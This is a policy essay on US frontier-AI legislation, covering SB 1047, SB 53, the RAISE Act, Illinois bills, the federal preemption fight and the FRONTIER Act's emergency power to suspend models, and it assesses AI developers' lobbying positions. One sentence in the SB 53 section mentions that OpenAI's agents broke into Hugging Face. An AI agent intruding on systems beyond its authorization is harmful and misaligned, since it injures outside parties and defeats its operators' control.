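In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do.

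These reasons call for different changes to the bill, since the point about small models favors covering more developers, while the point about basic functions favors demanding less. Wiener made much the same complaint in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, and added that Newsom's office could have raised these concerns while there was still time to change the text. He said the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

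Newsom didn't adopt OpenAI's argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. His message doesn't show how much the lobbying influenced him. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the veto on the technology industry's power. But eight members of Congress had also asked him to veto the bill, according to Fortune (2024), and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

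Newsom convened experts to advise on next steps. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. It required companies to disclose their safety plans but gave no one the power to block a release.

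## Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

Frontier developers were much friendlier to the bills that followed SB 1047. Those bills relied mainly on disclosure, although the version of New York's bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited some releases.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. San Francisco Public Press counted five such companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

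The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires each of these companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover topics such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it uses outside evaluators, but the law doesn't define a dangerous model or require companies to use outside evaluators.

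A covered company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. Every three months, it normally has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all the law's duties.

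The strongest provision is probably the requirement that a company comply with its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the company can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a promise to pause, much as Anthropic did in February 2026. The law gives the state no power to delay or stop a model.

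### The audits California dropped

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added a requirement for third-party audits despite objections from the technology industry, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The audits would have started in 2030. Legislators removed the requirement on 5 September, a week before the final votes.

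Legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. The July draft had required companies to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it could lead to safety risks, but the final law requires a report only if someone is hurt or killed.

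It is unclear who asked for each change. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group. When the newspaper asked who had made the individual edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer. Anthropic may have argued for the audits, against them, or not at all, so it would be unfair to blame or credit it for their removal.

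### Who took a position before SB 53 passed

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after legislators removed the audits, so its endorsement applies only to the weaker bill. The outcome was still uncertain at that point, because neither chamber had held its final vote and Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill. Anthropic also sent a representative to support the bill at a hearing on 11 September, as the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) shows.

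Anthropic argued that without the law, companies would face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. This is the coordination defense applied to disclosure instead of development. But Anthropic also wrote that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and it praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It wanted later laws to reconsider the computing threshold, require more detail about tests and safeguards, and let regulators update the rules. Letting regulators update the rules would restore something like the power that legislators had just taken from the attorney general. Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore the audits or to create a power to stop a model.

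OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), sent Newsom a letter on 11 August titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Without naming SB 53, he asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state rules once it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, and it already worked with CAISI, the US Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. The proposal would have put OpenAI in compliance with California's rules almost immediately.

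There is a reasonable argument for this, since duplicate paperwork wastes time and federal agencies can run tests that need national security expertise, which a state lacks. But under Lehane's proposal, a company would qualify by signing up to another framework, and California could not act if the company then ignored it. The final law handles this better, but only for incident reports. The state may accept compliance with federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, and a company that chooses this option but breaks the federal rules also violates California law. If OpenAI only wanted to avoid duplication, it could have asked for a similar clause covering the rest of the bill.

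Lehane also wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit from inconsistent rules that burdened their American competitors. This objection is weak against a law that mostly required American developers to publish documents, though it would be serious against one that slowed them down.

It is debatable whether OpenAI opposed the bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against it, but the committee's register of supporters and opponents doesn't list OpenAI, Google or Meta. At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms weren't taking a position, and he replied that he couldn't speak for them. The letter is better evidence than the register, and it suggests that OpenAI tried to make state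 rules easier for companies like itself without openly opposing the bill.

Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote jointly that they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. They objected that it exempted smaller developers from most duties, arguing that small companies can also build dangerous models and citing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. This was a request for wider coverage, as one would expect if the objection were sincere. But the same letter also asked for weaker enforcement, including at least 60 days for developers to fix a violation before facing a penalty.

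Another group, the Chamber of Progress, complained about a $100 million threshold for computing costs that isn't in the final text. Its letter, quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), may have been out of date, since the amendments were only days old. Either way, the trade groups' objections are weak evidence of what any one developer wanted.

### The subpoenas

OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits in 2025 while defending a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Two of them had backed SB 53. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, was one of the bill's three sponsors, and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, was a registered supporter.

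Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now Encode's general counsel, made the dispute public in October 2025. He said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill, including those with legislators. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who had written the letter against SB 1047, replied that Encode had filed in support of Musk's case without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind the group. He also said that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards.

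Kwon's explanation accounts for some of what OpenAI asked for. A company facing a lawsuit from a billionaire rival has an obvious reason to ask whether he is paying the groups that support his case. The request for Encode's messages to legislators about a transparency law is much harder to explain, unless OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding that campaign as well. Whatever OpenAI intended, a group with a few employees now has to consider legal bills before it campaigns for a law that OpenAI dislikes. The subpoena makes the evading hypothesis somewhat more likely for OpenAI, but because it was part of a real lawsuit, it is weaker evidence than a letter written to defeat a bill.

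### Praise after the signing

After Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, companies that had not supported it began to praise it. A Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to Tech Policy Press, though SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson added the condition "if implemented correctly".

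KQED said other developers got "behind Wiener's effort" this time. But like the employers who accepted the Social Security Act once it was law, these companies praised SB 53 when their support could no longer help it pass. OpenAI's condition also suggests that it may have cared about how officials would apply the law.

In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger security throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law that imposed similar safeguards on its rivals might therefore slow them too, though it wouldn't let the state order a delay.

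Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, but accepted that the protections might also be necessary. The moat argument is weaker because the law exempts start-ups below the $500 million revenue threshold from most of its requirements. At first, the new costs would therefore fall mainly on OpenAI's large rivals. A company that has already paid for safeguards can still gain by making those rivals pay for them too.

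OpenAI made the request in a LinkedIn post on 21 August, ten days before California's legislative session ended, so legislators had little time to act on it that year. OpenAI also had a damaged reputation to repair. The request will be better evidence if OpenAI supports a specific bill next session and keeps supporting it when trade groups object.

### How New York's release ban disappeared

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) sets out the changes, and the table lists the most relevant ones.

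| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $5 million spent on computing for one frontier model, and more than $100 million in total | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for most duties |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
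| Reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Special whistleblower protections | Yes | None |
| Reports on risks from internal use | None | Normally every three months |

Most of the original bill concerned disclosure, but its prohibition on release made it a restraint on developers as well. It passed both chambers, and insiders thought an outright veto unlikely, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The bill also covered developers with no revenue, which SB 53 mostly exempts. One likely example is Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. A frontier developer that wanted shared restraint had about six months to ask Hochul to keep the prohibition.

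Anthropic had no position on the bill when it passed, according to a social media post that June by Jack Clark, the company's cofounder and head of policy. Clark thought some definitions were too broad, and worried that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. The bill applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing, which exempted ordinary start-ups. But his point about fines has some merit for a company just above that threshold, because a $10 million fine would equal about a tenth of its computing spending. Legislators could have addressed his complaints by tightening the definitions and cutting the fines while keeping the ban on dangerous releases.

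Hochul asked for the amendments, but who persuaded her is harder to establish. Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, had urged her to veto the bill. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in the state and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Alex Bores, the sponsor whom Leading the Future later spent heavily to defeat, told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies two early drafts. Some responded with "very substantive engagement", while certain Californian venture capital groups offered no edits and later paid for the campaign against the bill. That campaign is good evidence of the venture capitalists' position, but it doesn't show which changes any frontier developer requested.

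The official aim of matching California's law can't fully explain the changes either. A shared standard makes compliance cheaper, but the amended act still has a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53 and higher fines for repeat violations. It also creates an office with broad power to write new rules, and requires large developers to register with it and pay a fee before they operate a frontier model in New York. Hochul was willing to differ from California in these ways, so she could have kept the ban on dangerous releases as well.

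OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the act after Hochul signed it in December, and Anthropic said Congress should build on what the two states had done. But Hochul and the legislators had already agreed to amend the act to remove the release ban. The companies' support is therefore weak evidence that either would have accepted the original version, although Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had publicly backed the California law before its outcome was settled.

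### A liability shield in Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic openly took opposite sides on Illinois's SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced in February 2026. The bill would protect frontier developers from liability when their models cause "critical harms", as long as the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and met one other condition (PPC Land, 2026). The protection would cover the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, including when someone used a model to make a biological or nuclear weapon.

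OpenAI backed the bill. Wired first reported in April that Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told Fortune (2026) that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

Anthropic's opposition to the liability shield fits its 2024 request that SB 1047 rely more on liability after a catastrophe than on penalties before one. If a company opposes early enforcement and also accepts a liability shield, the law can do very little to deter carelessness. Anthropic at least kept to its argument for liability, even though protection from lawsuits would have been valuable to any frontier developer. This is better evidence than its endorsement of SB 53 that it isn't simply evading rules, though a company can accept liability after a disaster and still oppose any power to stop a release.

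OpenAI's support for a state bill that would reduce its own liability is difficult to reconcile with its earlier objections to state action. In 2024 it argued that frontier AI was a matter for Congress, and OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. A company that sincerely believes states shouldn't regulate frontier AI might still want their protection while it waits for Congress. But OpenAI applied its objection much more strictly to bills that would have added to its duties than to one that would have reduced its legal risk.

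Another Illinois measure, SB 315, requires independent audits from 2028, two years earlier than California's abandoned draft would have. Supporting it would be a better test of a company than supporting SB 53, because a developer that follows its own framework carelessly has more to fear from an outside inspector than from a duty to publish. But an audit can only reveal a problem, and another law would have to provide the power to delay a release.

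### What support for these laws shows

The timing of the companies' positions on the two main laws is informative.

| | Before the outcome was settled | After the governor signed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on SB 53 | Endorsed it, without the audits | Welcomed it |
| OpenAI on SB 53 | Asked California to accept other frameworks instead | Welcomed it "if implemented correctly", and later asked for a stricter version |
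| Meta on SB 53 | No registered position | Called it "a positive step" |
| Google on SB 53 | No registered position | |
| Anthropic on the RAISE Act | No position when it passed, with criticism from Clark | Expressed support |

Anthropic's early endorsement of SB 53 distinguishes it from companies that waited, as does its position on the Illinois shield. Neither shows that the company would accept a slowdown. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

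These laws do a little more than codify what companies already do, though. California's legislature also found that not every developer was reporting enough. Bores told Transformer that he wrote the RAISE Act because companies had not kept to the spirit of promises they made to the White House in 2023, and were releasing models without publishing safety information. So a legal duty to publish burdens some companies, though much less than losing the freedom to release a model would.

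Supporters of transparency laws can reply that nobody could enforce a later limit on dangerous models without knowing which companies have them, how those companies test them and when something goes wrong. Reports on how companies use their models internally would help enforce limits that apply before release. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor of SB 53, called transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy" that can guide later rules.

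This argument works best in the version of the two-company game where each company prefers to pause if the other does too. Suppose company A puts the chance that B will pause at 40%. It expects a payoff of 1.4 from racing and 1.2 from pausing, so it races. If reliable information about B raises A's estimate to 60%, the expected payoffs become 1.8 from pausing and 1.6 from racing, so A pauses. In that case, a transparency law could help bring about restraint without ordering anyone to slow down. It would not help if each company preferred to race whatever the other did.

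SB 53 provides only limited information of this kind. Companies write their own summaries, and those about internal use are confidential, so rivals can't read them. Companies can also redact trade secrets from their public documents, and San Francisco Public Press noted that the law gives the state no authority to inspect the redacted text. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted documents.

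Independent audits would fill much of this gap, because rivals and regulators have little reason to trust a developer's description of itself. A company that defends transparency laws as a first step towards shared restraint should therefore campaign for audits and for the state's right to see unredacted plans. Anthropic's September 2025 suggestions for improving SB 53 included neither.

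## The proposed moratorium on state laws and the fight over federal preemption

States can regulate AI companies only as long as Congress lets them. In 2025 and 2026, the White House and members of Congress tried several times to block state AI laws, and some frontier developers had asked for something similar.

A moratorium that bans state AI laws without putting a federal rule in their place is an unusually good test of the claim that AI companies would slow down if everyone had to. A company that would slow down on that condition needs an authority that can bind every developer. In 2025 Congress had passed no safety rules for frontier developers, so within the US that authority could only come from the states. Such a moratorium would have freed every developer from state rules without easing the competition between them. It would also have put no limit on Chinese labs, so competition with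 China explains a company's support for it only if the company wants American labs to go faster.

Preemption that comes with a real federal rule is different, because a federal law can give every developer in the country the same duties, which may coordinate them better than several state laws would. A company that wants shared restraint could support a federal law that displaces California's, provided the federal one is at least as strong. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who helped write the main federal bill, told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that "a preemption provision in a bill with no meaningful federal standard is a moratorium" and that she wouldn't sign one.

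### From the moratorium to a federal bill

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal rule in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Blocks most AI laws | None |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenges them in court and withholds federal money | None |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework | Asks Congress to stop states regulating AI development | A "minimally burdensome" standard |
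| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Blocks laws on developing models for three years | Safety plans, disclosure and audits |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Blocks laws in three areas, with no end date | The same, plus emergency orders to stop a model |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Blocks only laws weaker than the federal one | A revised FRONTIER Act |

The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, since even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for it, voted to remove it once he had lost. In June the moratorium still had a real chance of becoming law, so a company's position that month could have mattered.

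Republicans tried again that autumn. House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Alvarez 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). But Republicans left preemption out of the bill (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

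Trump then acted without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to cancel state laws.

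The order and other moves by the administration still put pressure on the states. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's transparency bill for frontier developers and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the Utah Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one, before any court had ruled on the Justice Department's and xAI's lawsuits against the 2024 law.

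In March the White House sent Congress a framework for a national law. It called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*), but it would have let them keep enforcing general child protection laws. The administration's attitude to safety then began to change. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

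Two days later Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan saw the expiry date as a way to force Congress to return to the subject. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, complained that the draft turned the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers also opposed the three-year freeze, saying they expected the industry to use the clause in court against state laws that Congress had not meant to block.

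The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause and introduced the safety provisions in July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill appears to have had neither a hearing nor a vote by early December.

### Who backed the moratorium before the vote

OpenAI asked for relief from state laws two months before the House voted on the moratorium. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for Trump's AI Action Plan, it complained about 781 AI bills in the states. It proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government and in return be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models. Two years earlier, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, OpenAI had openly advocated licensing those models.

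The March proposal came before anyone had introduced the moratorium and didn't endorse it, but it would have had much the same effect on the companies that took part, by replacing binding state rules with a voluntary arrangement. Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that companies would struggle to comply with 50 different sets of rules, and he asked for a single, light federal framework.

In its submission to the Action Plan, Google also asked for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier AI. In June 2025, while the Senate was still deciding on the ten-year moratorium, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging senators to pass it. The report is the best evidence that those four companies backed the moratorium before the vote, but it is weaker than a signed letter because lobbyists who act for several companies may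 go further than some of them would like. The report fits well with Google's own request.

That month, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said publicly that the ban would hold the field back. His remarks are evidence of his own views, much as Brockman's donations are evidence of Brockman's. Microsoft could have adopted his position as its own.

Anthropic, by contrast, opposed the moratorium. Journalists reported in May that it was privately lobbying against the measure, and on 5 June Amodei argued against it in the New York Times. He said he understood the worry about inconsistent state laws and competition with China, but called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" when AI could change the world within two years. He wanted Congress to require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks. That federal standard could then replace the state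 laws.

Amodei's article asked for a federal transparency law, and he was willing to give up the state laws to get one. His position fits a company that wants all AI companies to be restrained, but it also fits one that wants to shape the rules.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of publicly opposing a bare moratorium is 0.6 for a sincere company, which would slow down if everyone had to, 0.05 for one trying to evade regulation, and 0.3 for one trying to shape the rules. If a company is either sincere or evading, with equal probability, its opposition has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises the probability that it is sincere from 50% to 92%. If it is either sincere or rule-shaping, the ratio is only 2, and the probability rises from 50% to 67%. Anthropic's opposition is therefore good evidence that it wasn't trying to escape regulation, but modest evidence that it would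 accept a slowdown.

By the same reasoning, backing the moratorium is evidence against a company's sincerity. Suppose a sincere company would have a 5% chance of supporting a moratorium and an evading company a 60% chance. If a company were initially judged 50% likely to be sincere, its support would lower that to about 8%. That figure would be too low for Microsoft or Amazon, because the evidence about them is secondhand. It matters less for Meta, because Meta has never claimed that it would accept a general slowdown.

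Google's position is the most awkward. A ban on state laws would not have advanced the worldwide agreement that Hassabis wants, and would have removed one of the few ways to require even the "minimum standards" he mentioned at Davos.

### What opposition cost Anthropic

Amodei published his article while the president was pressing Congress to pass the bill containing the moratorium. White House officials were already angry with Anthropic over its lobbying. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to capture regulators and of causing a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

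Amodei published a reply a week later. He stressed how often Anthropic agreed with the administration and repeated that the company preferred a uniform federal standard to many state laws. He also defended its support for SB 53, so the pressure seems to have changed Anthropic's tone more than its position.

It is harder to show that opposing the moratorium cost Anthropic money. Two weeks after the Senate vote, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, as it did OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's later troubles in Washington had other stated causes, such as the cybersecurity concerns behind the government's decision to halt the launch of Fable in June 2026, so it would be an overstatement to attribute everything the administration did to Anthropic to the company's opposition to the moratorium.

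Still, Anthropic took a real risk, because it couldn't have known in June 2025 that the Senate would vote 99 to 1 against the moratorium or that it would get the contract. It also stood to gain a better reputation among safety-minded customers and staff, but it could have gained much of that by endorsing a bill with no chance of passing, without angering a government that buys its products.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

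The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies in three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has used, or begun using, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
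| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Give a licensed outside body continuing access to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

Much of this resembles SB 53, but the bill fills several gaps in the California law. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company couldn't meet the law just by following a weak one. The licensed bodies, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, could see unredacted documents at any time. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

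The standard for judging safeguards is less demanding than it sounds. The licensed body would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A model expected to produce $500 billion of benefits, with a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, would pass easily because its expected damage is $50 billion. A company that forecasts enormous benefits from AI would also find the standard easier to meet.

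The bill's most important provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's training, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a risk that is present or impending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a licensed body that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

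The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would get a warning and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. It could also ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Orders would also cover modified versions of the model and, in most cases, later models trained largely on its outputs.

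Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that ignored an order from the Secretary could owe $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million over 90 days, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary could stop a release without first persuading a judge, whereas SB 1047 would have required California's attorney general to persuade one. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the Secretary's order until it became final.

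The FRONTIER Act is a restraining rule, and on paper a stronger one than SB 1047. It is binding, covers every major American developer, and applies to training as well as release. It also covers foreign developers that operate in US commerce, though enforcing an order against a lab in China would be difficult.

However, the power to issue these orders doesn't quite meet the coordination defense's condition that everyone has to slow down. Each order names a single developer, so one company might be restricted while its rivals carried on. Slowing the whole field would take a separate order and finding for each company. The power also depends on an official whom the president can remove at will and who may never use it.

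A company could support the emergency power as a way to protect itself from the government. The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials have already halted one model launch, so developers may prefer written findings, deadlines and hearings to ad hoc White House decisions. Support for this section would be better evidence of sincerity if the company also resisted efforts to narrow the grounds for an order.

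### What it would do to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. Trahan's summary says the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still pass laws on how people use AI, on the protection of minors and on their own purchases. Their attorneys general could sue companies for breaking the federal act's disclosure, reporting and audit rules.

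The clause may leave room for a state to ban dangerous releases. It prevents states from requiring outside certification or approval before a company trains or releases a model, so a state licensing system would be illegal. But a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, like the one Hochul removed from the RAISE Act, doesn't obviously fall into any of the three areas. A company would probably argue in court that enforcing such a ban requires an outside evaluation. If a developer asks Congress to close this gap, that will be strong evidence of its attitude to restraint.

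Timing is a larger problem. ARI objected that the bill would block the state laws immediately, while the market for outside verification would take years to set up. Companies would also have a year to publish their first federal safety frameworks. During that year, the act would work as a moratorium on SB 53's requirement to publish and follow a framework, because the state duty would be unenforceable and no federal duty would have replaced it. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready.

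ARI also complained that the preemption has no expiry date. The three-year limit that critics and reporters still sometimes mention comes from the June draft. The introduced bill would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Despite these faults, the narrower clause won over some critics. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought the June draft would do more harm than good because it displaced too many state laws, but he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the draft but endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Their change of position suggests that much of the opposition in June was to the breadth of the preemption.

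### The patchwork argument

The main argument for preemption is that companies can't reasonably comply with 50 different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

Neither number is very informative about frontier safety. States enacted only 131 of those bills, or about 12%, and the count covers AI laws of every kind. About $561 billion of the estimated saving is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The main laws aimed at catastrophic risk come from California, New York and Illinois, and New York rewrote its law largely to match California's.

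*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a better example, which CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave at a debate in Washington on 1 December 2026. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. A company can't solve that problem by being more careful. But the FRONTIER Act leaves the protection of minors to the states, so it would do little to resolve this conflict. Schruers also worried about small businesses, but the act's heaviest duties don't apply to them.

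Inconsistent state rules are less of a burden for a frontier developer than for many other companies. A developer usually won't train a separate model for each state, and it can often build one that meets the strictest law and release it everywhere. It faces a conflict only if one state requires what another forbids. Butler argued at the same debate that the courts' ordinary preemption rules can settle direct conflicts between state and federal law, and that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

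States can also try out rules before Congress adopts them. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the failed Utah bill, called the states "laboratories of democracy". He accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to stay free to regulate fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

Some of the patchwork argument still holds despite these replies. If 20 states required different audits of the same model, safety staff would spend time on paperwork they could have spent on the model. A company that would gladly slow down could still want a single rulebook, so what matters is which rulebook it asks for. OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have replaced state rules with a voluntary partnership, while Amodei's would have replaced them with a weak but binding federal duty. The FRONTIER Act would offer both of them a single federal standard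 with a power to stop models.

### Who supports the bill, and who would accept a floor

Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. Other industry groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July, Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected praise for the FRONTIER Act in *What They're Saying*, which quoted research institutes and advocacy groups but no AI company. The sponsors had good reason to advertise a frontier developer's endorsement if they had one.

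Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large AI developers already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. He didn't name the developers or mention the power to suspend a model. Their position on that power would show whether they accept restraint.

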